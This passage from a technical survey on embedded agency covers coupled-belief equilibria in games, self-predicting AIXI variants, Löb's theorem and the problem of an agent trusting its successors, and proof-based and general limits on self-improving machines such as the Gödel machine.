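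If m(k) never falls below 0.1, this works only when α is above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. With α = 0.05, c never exceeds about 0.34, and the copies defect forever. They forecast each other accurately, but they cannot tell from the record whether they are copies or separate agents that always defect, because both hypotheses predict the same moves.

### Equilibria for coupled beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues introduce two alternatives to Nash equilibrium, in which the other players' policies may vary when one player deviates.

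In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's own mixture, and each mixture assigns the true probabilities to the actual course of play. Players may disagree about what would have happened if play had gone differently. In the ε version, each mixture's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to ε in total.

Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence for infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all the moves. If each player's mixture contains a grain of truth and gives every finite history a positive probability, then for any ε, there is a time after which play forms an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. For games with private observations, they prove a similar result for a version of the equilibrium that allows private histories to be correlated.

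An embedded equilibrium replaces private opinions about deviations with a common probability distribution q over the universes that count as possible, given how the players are related. The true policies determine what follows an action that a player sometimes takes, while q determines what follows an action that the player never takes. Each policy must be a best response to these combined probabilities. If all players have the same mixture, play in the repeated game eventually comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

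In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose q allows only matching moves. If both players cooperate, a player who switched to defecting would get 1 instead of 2, because the other would defect too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is not, since switching to cooperation would raise the payoff from 1 to 2. If q makes the players independent, mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not. Which outcomes count as equilibria therefore depends on q, which Meulemans and colleagues say could come from a natural fact such as kinship or from a designer who makes an agent play against itself. The definition alone doesn't settle whether q should hold the other player's move fixed, as a causal theorist might think it should.

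### Whether an action should count as evidence

The clearest argument for coupled beliefs is that they give better predictions, since copies never make mismatched moves. But a causal theorist can accept those predictions and still reject the evidential choice, because defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whichever move the copy makes.

Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. The first reason will not persuade someone who thinks that cooperating here is a mistake, and the second concerns convenience rather than rationality. The rule also treats every correlation in the prior alike. Joint AIXI pressed a button that had no effect on its reward because pressing it was evidence that the reward would be high, and an embedded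 agent with similar beliefs would do the same. As Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, S measures any coupling, whether or not it reflects a real similarity. An agent whose prior linked its own defection to the other player's cooperation would value defecting at 3.

Agents can also cooperate because of faulty causal reasoning. In another of their examples, a decoupled agent considers the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. If two such agents give this hypothesis a high enough prior probability, they learn to cooperate, each believing that its move causes the other's. Their observations never contradict this belief. Cooperation alone is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent is reasoning about similarity or has the wrong causal model.

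### When the environment interferes with the agent

Wyeth proposes an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which applies Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle to the joint sequence of actions and percepts. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward, conditional on the history and that action. As in Self-AIXI, its mixture over programs predicts all later actions. Programs with access to the oracle can carry out the agent's policy, so the agent's forecasts of what it actually does and sees converge to the truth.

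Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and the product of separate mixtures over policies and environments dominate each other, so each can learn whatever the other can. They may still differ in their conditional forecasts for actions the agent doesn't take, because dominance does not control those forecasts.

Predicting its own later actions helps an agent most when something can interfere with them. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 1, wrecking it 0 and skipping it 0.7, and the robot misbehaves 40% of the time in radioactive rooms. AIXI values entering a radioactive room at 1 because it plans to behave properly once inside, so it goes back in after every failure. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its record that entering is worth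 0.6, so it skips the room.

Wyeth represents interference as a function that may replace the agent's chosen action with another, depending on the history so far. Permanent damage to the agent's code fits this description if it changes every action after some event. The agent can learn to predict the results if programs with access to the oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the interference. If the interference also has some fixed chance of producing each possible action, the agent gains experience of all of them, and its choices become nearly optimal given the interference it will face later.

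The new agent does less well when the interference follows a fixed rule that it could compensate for. If the hardware always swaps two buttons, the agent still selects the button it wants pressed, and the hardware presses the other one. The older AIXI variant, which compares its chosen actions with its observed ones, can learn to select the opposite button. An engineer with swapped wires would probably prefer that variant, but Wyeth finds the new agent's answer fairly reasonable, since a decision theory is supposed to identify the best action for an agent that is in control.

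### Actions the agent is almost sure not to take

An agent that predicts itself well assigns very small probabilities to the actions it does not choose. Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle never assigns probability zero to any finite history, so the evidential formula never becomes 0/0. Wyeth leaves open what happens when an agent, by learning or by reading its own source code, comes to assign an action a probability very close to zero.

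Meulemans and colleagues treat an action of probability zero as the limit of actions with small positive probabilities. Different limits can give the action different values. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 0.999. If it assigns the remaining 0.001 to mutual defection, it expects defecting to be worth 1 and prefers to cooperate for 2. If it assigns the 0.001 to defecting while the other player cooperates, it expects defecting to be worth 3. Replacing 0.001 with ever smaller numbers changes neither value, although both sets of beliefs approach certainty that the players will cooperate. An agent with the second set will try defecting and learn from the result, but an agent with the first set prefers to cooperate, so it is less likely to run the test that could correct its beliefs.

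In this way, an inaccurate forecast can become self-confirming. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are unknown, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. It is enough for each player to expect disaster after any deviation. Players who converge to such an equilibrium in such games therefore predict their actual experience correctly, but they may still play arbitrarily badly.

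Wyeth tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is almost certain of the true environment and almost certain that it follows its own decision rule. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its rule and that the rule's output is to stay. It assigns the other 1% to a hypothesis in which it malfunctions, jumps and almost certainly sinks. Jumping would contradict the first hypothesis, so conditional on jumping, the agent is sure that it is malfunctioning, and jumping looks nearly worthless. It therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted. If it had been in the water, the same rule would have led it to swim.

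More exploration could help, since an agent that sometimes jumped would see itself swim. Thompson sampling adds such exploration for ordinary Bayesian agents, but Meulemans and colleagues leave extending it to coupled beliefs for future work. They prove that agents which plan increasingly far ahead, with shrinking errors, converge to approximate subjective equilibria without the off-policy condition. An agent that plans two steps ahead assigns jumping a value of 1, because it chooses the swim as part of the plan. But a robot that plans this way at the door of a radioactive room also assumes that it will control its next action inside.

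## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

The self-predicting agents of the previous section learn how they behave from a record of their past actions. An agent that is about to rewrite its code or build another agent has no such record for the new program, so it has to read the new code and work out what follows from it. Researchers have mostly studied this task with agents that reason by formal proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle for these agents.

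### Trusting a program one cannot predict

Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting an agent too capable to predict. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do. In *New report* (2015), MIRI announced a paper on the problem, *Vingean Reflection*, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

Standard planning methods assume the problem away, just as logical omniscience does. An agent that uses backward induction works out the best act for every situation at the last step, then at each earlier step back to the present. Its later versions can therefore hardly be more intelligent than it is.

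The *Vingean Reflection* paper compares the agent to the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer. They couldn't predict its moves in every position, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it played to win. A parent agent needs this kind of general knowledge about its successor. Fallenstein and Soares represent such knowledge with formal proofs, which they considered the best available model of abstract reasoning. They don't claim that a real agent would reason about the physical world this way, but people already use proof tools when they need very high confidence in a program.

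### Provability and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so we can code it as a number, much as a computer stores a text file. A program can check whether a given number codes a proof in T of a given sentence S. We can express this check in arithmetic, so we can also write an arithmetic sentence meaning "some number codes a proof of S in T". We write this sentence as □S, where □ is the provability predicate of T.

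If T is PA or a stronger theory whose axioms a program can list, three facts hold for all sentences A and B:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can verify the proof step by step.
2. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
3. T proves that □A implies □□A, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

The list does not include □S → S, "if S is provable, then S is true". Anyone who trusts T believes this for every S, and a theory for which it always holds is sound. But Löb's theorem states that T can prove an instance of it only when the instance is useless:

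If T proves □S → S, then T already proves S.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own text, and a similar construction gives, for any S, a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → S).

In words, L states "if this sentence is provable, then S". Now assume that T proves □S → S. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), which is half of the equivalence above.
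2. □L → □(□L → S), by applying the first two facts to line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □S), by the second fact.
4. □L → □S, because the third fact supplies □□L.
5. □L → S, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L states.
7. □L, by the first fact.
8. S, from lines 5 and 7.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) recounts that Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. If H is such a sentence, T proves □H → H by construction. T therefore proves H, so H is true.

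Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. T is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "0 = 1 is not provable" is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Why the parent cannot approve its own design

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent with goal G takes an act b only if it has proved in a theory T that b → G, meaning that the act will achieve the goal. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule in T. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that whenever the successor does b, □(b → G) holds, meaning that T proves b → G. To conclude that the successor's act will achieve the goal, the agent must infer b → G from □(b → G).

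By Löb's theorem, T proves that step only for acts b for which it already proves b → G. The parent could prove b → G for each act separately, but then it would be checking the successor move by move. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes the trust the parent needs as a proof that whatever any later agent concludes will be true. If T proved this for all acts at once, it would also prove that every act achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It prevents their agents from tiling, which means approving successors that share their design.

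Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the obstacle blocks even very cautious changes. They use another kind of agent, which has a fallback act for every situation and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested act has at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

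Suppose the agent's present fallback is to do nothing, with an expected utility of 0.5. The agent considers a rewrite after which its fallback acts will also be worth 0.5 in every situation. The new version will depart from them only if it proves that the departure is no worse, so the rewrite is worth at least 0.5 if whatever the new version proves is true. But if the agent could prove that everything provable in its own theory is true, Löb's theorem would give it a proof that every act is at least as good as the new fallback.

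### The procrastination paradox

Even though we trust the theory, we can't just give the agent the missing axiom, because a theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox suggests that less formal reasoners could have this problem too.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares have it reason roughly as follows.

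1. If the agent does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later.
2. Whatever it proves at the next step is true.
3. The button will therefore be pressed either way, so it is fine to wait.

The same argument is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't establish the second line about its own proofs. It therefore can't justify waiting, and it presses the button if that is its fallback act. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects the agent here, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

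In the forum thread *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a commenter objects that the agent's argument is invalid because it has an inductive step but no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent will be the last and will press the button. The objection is correct, but a countdown also limits the number of successors, and an agent that doesn't know of any last step needs another reason to press.

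An agent that uses a reflective oracle may put off pressing a button forever, even if its goal is to have the button pressed. Let F be a program that follows the agent's future and outputs 1 as soon as the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, F runs forever, and a reflective oracle may treat F as if it output 1. Waiting then appears exactly as good as pressing, and the oracle may break the tie in favour of waiting every time. In that case the agent never presses the button, even though all the oracle's answers satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle.

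In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to get around the obstacle is subject to almost the same paradox.

### A hierarchy that runs out

A theory can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can. Let T(0) be ZFC, and let T(n + 1) be T(n) plus axioms stating that whatever T(n) proves is true. A parent that reasons in T(7) can then approve a successor that reasons in T(6), which can approve one that reasons in T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T(0) and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

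Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. An agent could begin with a theory that combines all the T(n) and then pick any level for its successor, say the millionth, but the successor would have only a million rewrites left. Logicians extend such hierarchies with infinite indexes called ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is also finite. The loss of strength is also awkward because the parent wanted a more capable successor and gets one that can prove less.

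### One theory with a parameter

A construction of Fallenstein's, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It exploits the fact that parent and successor act at different times. A simple version adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for every statement A(κ):

If κ > 0 and □A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

Here □ means provability in the extended theory. An agent may therefore rely on the theory's theorems, but only after lowering the parameter by one. This is safe for every whole number κ, by induction. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ is 5, the axiom is true when κ is 6, because its conclusion is then about 5. All the theorems are therefore true when κ is 6 as well, and the same step works for each later number.

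Suppose the goal is to avoid a catastrophe, and each agent takes an action only if it can prove that no catastrophe will happen in the next κ steps. The successor acts one step after the parent. From the successor's proof, the parent can conclude only that there will be no catastrophe for κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. If the parent can also show that the step before the successor acts is safe, it has shown safety for the κ steps its own rule requires. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the process never has to stop.

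Each agent gets a guarantee up to κ, not a proof that the catastrophe will never happen. From outside, we can see that the guarantee holds for every value of κ. The method works less well for the button. When κ is 0, the successor's proof that someone will press the button gives the parent no information, so the parent cannot conclude that waiting is safe.

### Infinite sequences of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. The index now increases, so the agents never reach a last theory. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

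The theories in this sequence are consistent but not sound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which the axioms hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, someone can press the button at a step that comes after every ordinary step. Each agent's conclusion that a later agent will press the button is then true in the model, although nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

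Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano that avoids this result by asking for less. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent:

T(n) = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n + 1) is consistent".

For any particular n, PA can prove that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so T(n) proves that T(n + 1) is consistent. But PA can't prove that no number codes such a proof, so the argument doesn't work in PA for all n at once.

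The proof that these theories are consistent uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. The extra axiom of T(n) would then add nothing, so T(n) would be equivalent to PA. T(n − 1) would add the consistency of PA, T(n − 2) would add the consistency of T(n − 1), and so on down to T(0). ZFC can prove that every theory in such a finite sequence is consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T(0) is consistent.

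Now suppose T(0) were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, since a derivation of a contradiction can be checked, and could therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too. The consistency of the other theories follows one by one, because if T(1) were inconsistent, T(0) would prove both that T(1) is consistent and that it isn't. Since all the theories are consistent, their extra axioms are true, so the theories are sound.

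Consistency is enough to justify trust when the goal is for a property that a program can check to hold for every number. An example is "at no time is the world destroyed", if a program can compute the world's state at each time. If such a statement were false, PA could verify a counterexample, so any theory that extends PA and proves the statement would also prove its negation. Therefore, if T(n + 1) is consistent and proves such a statement, the statement is true, and T(n) can carry out this argument.

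The argument does not cover "Someone will press the button", which has a different form because it requires that something happen at some time. Each agent's theory is also slightly weaker than the one before, because T(n) proves that T(n + 1) is consistent and T(n + 1) cannot. But a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of its strength, can fall only finitely many times, so from some agent onwards all the theories are equally strong by this measure.

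Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards. Plan X is worth at least as much as plan Y if and only if, for every pair of times s and s′, what X has earned by s plus the most it could still earn is at least what Y has earned by s′. If the rewards and discount weights are computable fractions, a program can check each case, so the claim has the required form. Discounting also removes the incentive to delay. If pressing the button after t steps is worth 1/2^t, pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so an agent with a sound theory can't prove that waiting is as good.

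### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University, changes what an agent needs to prove before it acts. Suppose a machine reasons in a theory S and may perform an act once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude □A, which means that A is provable in S, but it can't infer A. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although the outcome is known in advance. In other cases, a short argument shows that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out.

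The obvious remedy, letting □A license whatever A licenses, fails in two cases that Weaver describes. In the first, the machine proves "A or □A". Either half would license the act, but the machine may be unable to prove either one. In the second, the machine proves that A(n) is provable for every number n, but it may be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

The second case occurs in every consistent theory S of the relevant kind. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every A(n) is provable in S. If n codes no such proof, S can prove A(n) by checking n, and if n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove that A(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

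Weaver adds a predicate for assertibility to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not the justification is a proof in some fixed formal system. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" for every sentence A, but not the converse. Adding the converse would mean assuming that all justifications are sound, including those that rely on the converse itself. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, so the system doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

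These restrictions keep self-reference from causing a contradiction. Let M be the sentence "M is not assertible". If M is true, it is assertible by the axiom, which contradicts M. So the system proves that M is false. If the system also had the converse, that only true sentences are assertible, it could infer that M is not assertible. But that is M itself, so M would be both true and false. Without the converse, the system cannot infer from M's falsity that M is not assertible.

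The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. One axiom states that the others are assertible, and assertibility carries over from premises to conclusions, so every line of every proof is assertible. The system can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system can't infer a statement from the fact that it is assertible, and so can't go on to conclude that it is consistent.

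Weaver then adds the rule that if A licenses an act, "A is assertible" licenses it too. This lets the machine act on the assistant's report, because whatever is provable is assertible. The rule also handles the two harder cases. If A(n) is assertible for each n, the axioms make the general statement assertible. Each half of "A or □A" implies that A is assertible, so the machine doesn't need to know which half is true.

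An agent that acts on assertible sentences would be in danger if false ones could count as assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic A, or that A is assertible, or that it is assertible that A is assertible, and so on. Consistency of S isn't enough, because if S consists of PA and the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

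So far, the machine has only had to accept reports about particular sentences. Before it can let a successor act on its own, it must approve every judgment the successor might make. Weaver suggests avoiding this problem by having the successor only prove theorems while the parent does the acting. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

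For successors that do act, Weaver introduces constants κ(1), κ(2), κ(3), … with κ(n) = κ(n + 1) + 1 for every n. Agent n acts if it can prove that the act makes the goal assertible κ(n) times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. A parent that relies on its successor's proof adds one layer of assertibility, and its own rule allows exactly one more layer than its successor's. All the agents can therefore use the same theory.

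Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these equations, so adding them all doesn't make the theory inconsistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy them all, since whole numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver concedes that this solution is nonstandard and thinks it unlikely that the problem, as posed, has a standard one. The rule also lets each agent merely activate the next, so a line of such agents could put off pressing the button forever.

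### Giving up self-knowledge

Weaver's agents know their axioms exactly but can't infer that what they may assert is true. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a different trade-off, in which a true theory can state either its own truth or exactly which program lists its theorems, but not both. A theory that states its own truth, one sentence at a time, can also state that some program lists its theorems, but not which one. An agent that plans to rewrite itself usually has its source code, so it could use such a theory only by ignoring something it knows.

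Ahrenbach tries to avoid the problem using epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only a self-referential sentence and the three facts about provability, so it also applies to other notions that share those properties. In standard epistemic logics, an agent knows every theorem of the logic and knows what follows from what it knows. Most also include or imply positive introspection, which means that an agent that knows A also knows that it knows A. These properties correspond to the three facts. If the agent can also reason about sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then S", Löb's theorem holds for its knowledge.

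The result makes these logics inconsistent, because they also have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom, so for any sentence A it knows "if I know A, then A is true". By Löb's theorem it then knows A, and since whatever it knows is true, every sentence is true. Logics of belief fail in a similar way. They usually include an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this about itself, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that S5 and KD45, the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief, both fail, as does the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's system.

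Ahrenbach's two replacements drop positive introspection, keep the axiom that knowledge is true, and weaken the link between belief and knowledge. Suppose Anna believes that her train leaves at nine. A strong principle would require her to believe that she knows it. Since knowledge implies belief, she would then believe that she believes it, and positive introspection would return for belief. Ahrenbach's first logic requires only that her beliefs not rule out her knowing it. The second is weaker and requires only that her knowledge not rule this out.

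Ahrenbach calls these logics Löb-safe because the proof of Löb's theorem no longer goes through. But a different self-referential sentence still leads to a contradiction, by an argument Richard Montague published in 1963. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know N, and this proves N. But the agent knows every theorem, so it also knows N, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only two principles, that knowledge is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep them. The logics are consistent as long as their language excludes sentences like N, but Ahrenbach criticizes the older systems because human-like agents can reason about such sentences.

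The parent that acts on proofs cannot drop introspection either. If its beliefs are the theorems of PA or a stronger theory, positive introspection is the third fact about provability, which holds because the parent can check its own proofs.

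## Rewriting one's own code on proof or test: the Gödel machine and its limits

The Gödel machine, which dates from 2003, is the best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself using proofs. The program can change any part of itself, including its proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* presents it as a general problem solver whose rewrites are all globally optimal.

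### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs on one computer. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm, which receives inputs and rewards and sends out actions. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, using six groups of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward axioms fix the value of inputs and the cost of computation. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
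- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond, for instance to some unknown but computable probability distribution.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the first step, including the code of both programs.
- Utility axioms define what the machine should maximize, usually the expected total reward over the rest of its life.

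The code can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs using a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third reads part of the memory and records its contents, with the time, as a theorem. Since no instruction can add an invalid line, a finished proof needs no further checking.

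Each technique w has a weight P(w), and the weights sum to at most 1. In phase i, the searcher runs w for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. For example, a technique with weight 1/1,024 that needs 1,000 steps to find a useful proof gets 1,024 steps in phase 20. By the end of that phase, the whole search has taken at most about 2.1 million steps, not counting those spent resetting the memory between runs.

Along with its proof, a technique writes a candidate program called switchprog. The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem of the form

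u(state at time t, with the switch at 1) > u(state at time t, with the switch at 0),

where u is the expected utility from then on. With the switch at 1, the machine hands control to switchprog. With the switch at 0, it keeps its present code and goes on searching. The time t lies slightly in the future because the machine needs a moment to recognize that it has proved the right theorem. If enough time remains, it sets the switch to 1, waits until t has passed and runs switchprog, which may overwrite both original programs.

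### The global optimality theorem

Suppose the machine would earn 10 over the rest of its life if it never changed, and it has found a rewrite that would raise the total to 12. If it would soon find another rewrite that raises the total to 13 by continuing to search, then leaving the switch at 0 is worth 13. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and doesn't make that rewrite.

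Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes one step because the value of waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber adds that the proof covers later changes by the new program, since a rewrite that led to destructive rewrites would have low utility now.

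The proof is this short because the target theorem already states its conclusion. "Optimal" therefore means only that switching beats what this particular searcher would otherwise have achieved. If a program worth 100 exists but the searcher would never prove anything about it, the machine may still switch to the one worth 12.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because a consistent theory can contain false axioms. Suppose the environment axioms wrongly state that pressing a certain button yields 1 unit of utility per press. The machine may then prove that it should become a program that presses the button forever, without ever deriving a contradiction. The switch is a real improvement only if what the axioms imply about utility is true.

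The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable, and that a machine with limited time and memory will miss improvements with very long proofs. He replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt changes that they can't prove to be improvements, so the comparison holds only for changes that are guaranteed to be improvements.

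Schmidhuber contrasts the Gödel machine with AIXItl, whose proof search is fixed. He estimates that such fixed methods typically have a constant slowdown of far more than 10^1000, which they can never remove. A Gödel machine could remove it by replacing its own proof searcher, so the most important rewrite is a better searcher.

### Approving a faster proof checker

Critics object that the machine can't justify this rewrite in the natural way. Suppose a simplified machine has 100 hours to work on a task. For the first 50 hours, it examines pairs, each with a candidate program and a supposed proof that the candidate would do better. It rewrites itself as the first candidate with a valid proof. If it finds none, it runs its original solver for the remaining 50 hours.

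Suppose a candidate differs from the present machine only in having a faster proof checker. It seems better because it will examine more proofs and so find more improvements. This argument assumes that any program the new machine proves to be better really is better. The present machine can't prove this in general, because of the Löbian obstacle from the previous section. It also can't prove that its own axioms are consistent.

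This removes much of the appeal of self-improvement, because a faster proof searcher pays off mainly through proofs that the machine has not yet seen and has no general reason to trust. The machine therefore lacks a strong reason to spend a quarter of its time doubling the searcher's speed, the next eighth doubling it again, and so on.

Schmidhuber's paper contains the best reply. To prove a target theorem, the machine only has to show which option is worth more, without calculating either value. He argues that doubling the speed of part of the searcher may easily save more than the small amount of time the change takes, whatever the exact gain.

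The reply works if both versions would make the same later rewrites. Suppose the new machine examines the same proofs in 25 hours instead of 50 and gives the time it saves to the solver. The old machine would have accepted any rewrite that the new one accepts, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether those rewrites are good. The machine only needs to prove that the extra solving time helps.

If the new machine instead spends the time it saves on further proofs, it may accept a rewrite the old one would never have reached, and the problem of trust arises again. In Schmidhuber's full design, the proof search has no fixed end, so a faster searcher normally reaches new proofs within a limited lifetime. Each target theorem also includes the time of the switch, so even an exact speed-up changes the theorems that later rewrites require.

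The machine can still justify some other rewrites. It can adopt a better solver that makes no further changes to itself, if it can prove directly how well that solver performs. It can also adopt a searcher with weaker axioms, if its own axioms prove the weaker ones sound, but it can do this only a finite number of times, as in the hierarchy of theories in the previous section. The objection is informal, and its proponents grant that the machine might find a less obvious justification for a faster searcher.

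### No program accepts exactly the improvements

Löb's theorem limits machines that require proof, but a machine could also use tests, simulations or any other computable method. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to all of these methods. It studies a gate, which is a program V that takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q.

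Let the score J(p) be 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own text and works as follows on input 0:

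1. Compute V(p, q).
2. Output 0 if V accepts q, and output 1 if V rejects it.

The gate always halts, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. ∎

The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as expected reward in an environment, as long as some program scores higher than another. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

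Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting everything, and completeness alone by accepting everything. A gate that accepts only with a proof in a sound theory is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every pair (p, q) that such a gate accepts, but no program can list every improvement, because that would require recognizing every p that runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would produce the second, which is impossible. The Gödel machine would therefore miss some improvements even if the problem of trusting its successors were solved.

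The difficulty remains even if the searcher has to find only one improvement instead of judging every candidate. Suppose it receives p and the code of a generator that proposes replacements. It must return an improvement if the generator proposes any, and otherwise report that it found none. Let the generator propose a program q first and p itself every time after that. The program q runs the searcher on p and this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it doesn't. The searcher therefore either returns a program that is no improvement or misses the only improvement available.

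A gate that flips coins also fails, even if it only has to judge each candidate correctly with probability two thirds. If it halts on every sequence of coin flips, a deterministic program can try all the sequences, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept when that is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Randomizing helped the reflective oracle because its rules allow either answer at the threshold, whereas a gate must be right most of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists.

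### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the searcher considers only a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each one, it can run them all and return the first that beats p. It is then sound, and it finds an improvement in J_T whenever the proposals include one. The self-referential candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the searcher within T steps. The searcher takes longer than that, since it runs candidates for up to T steps each, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

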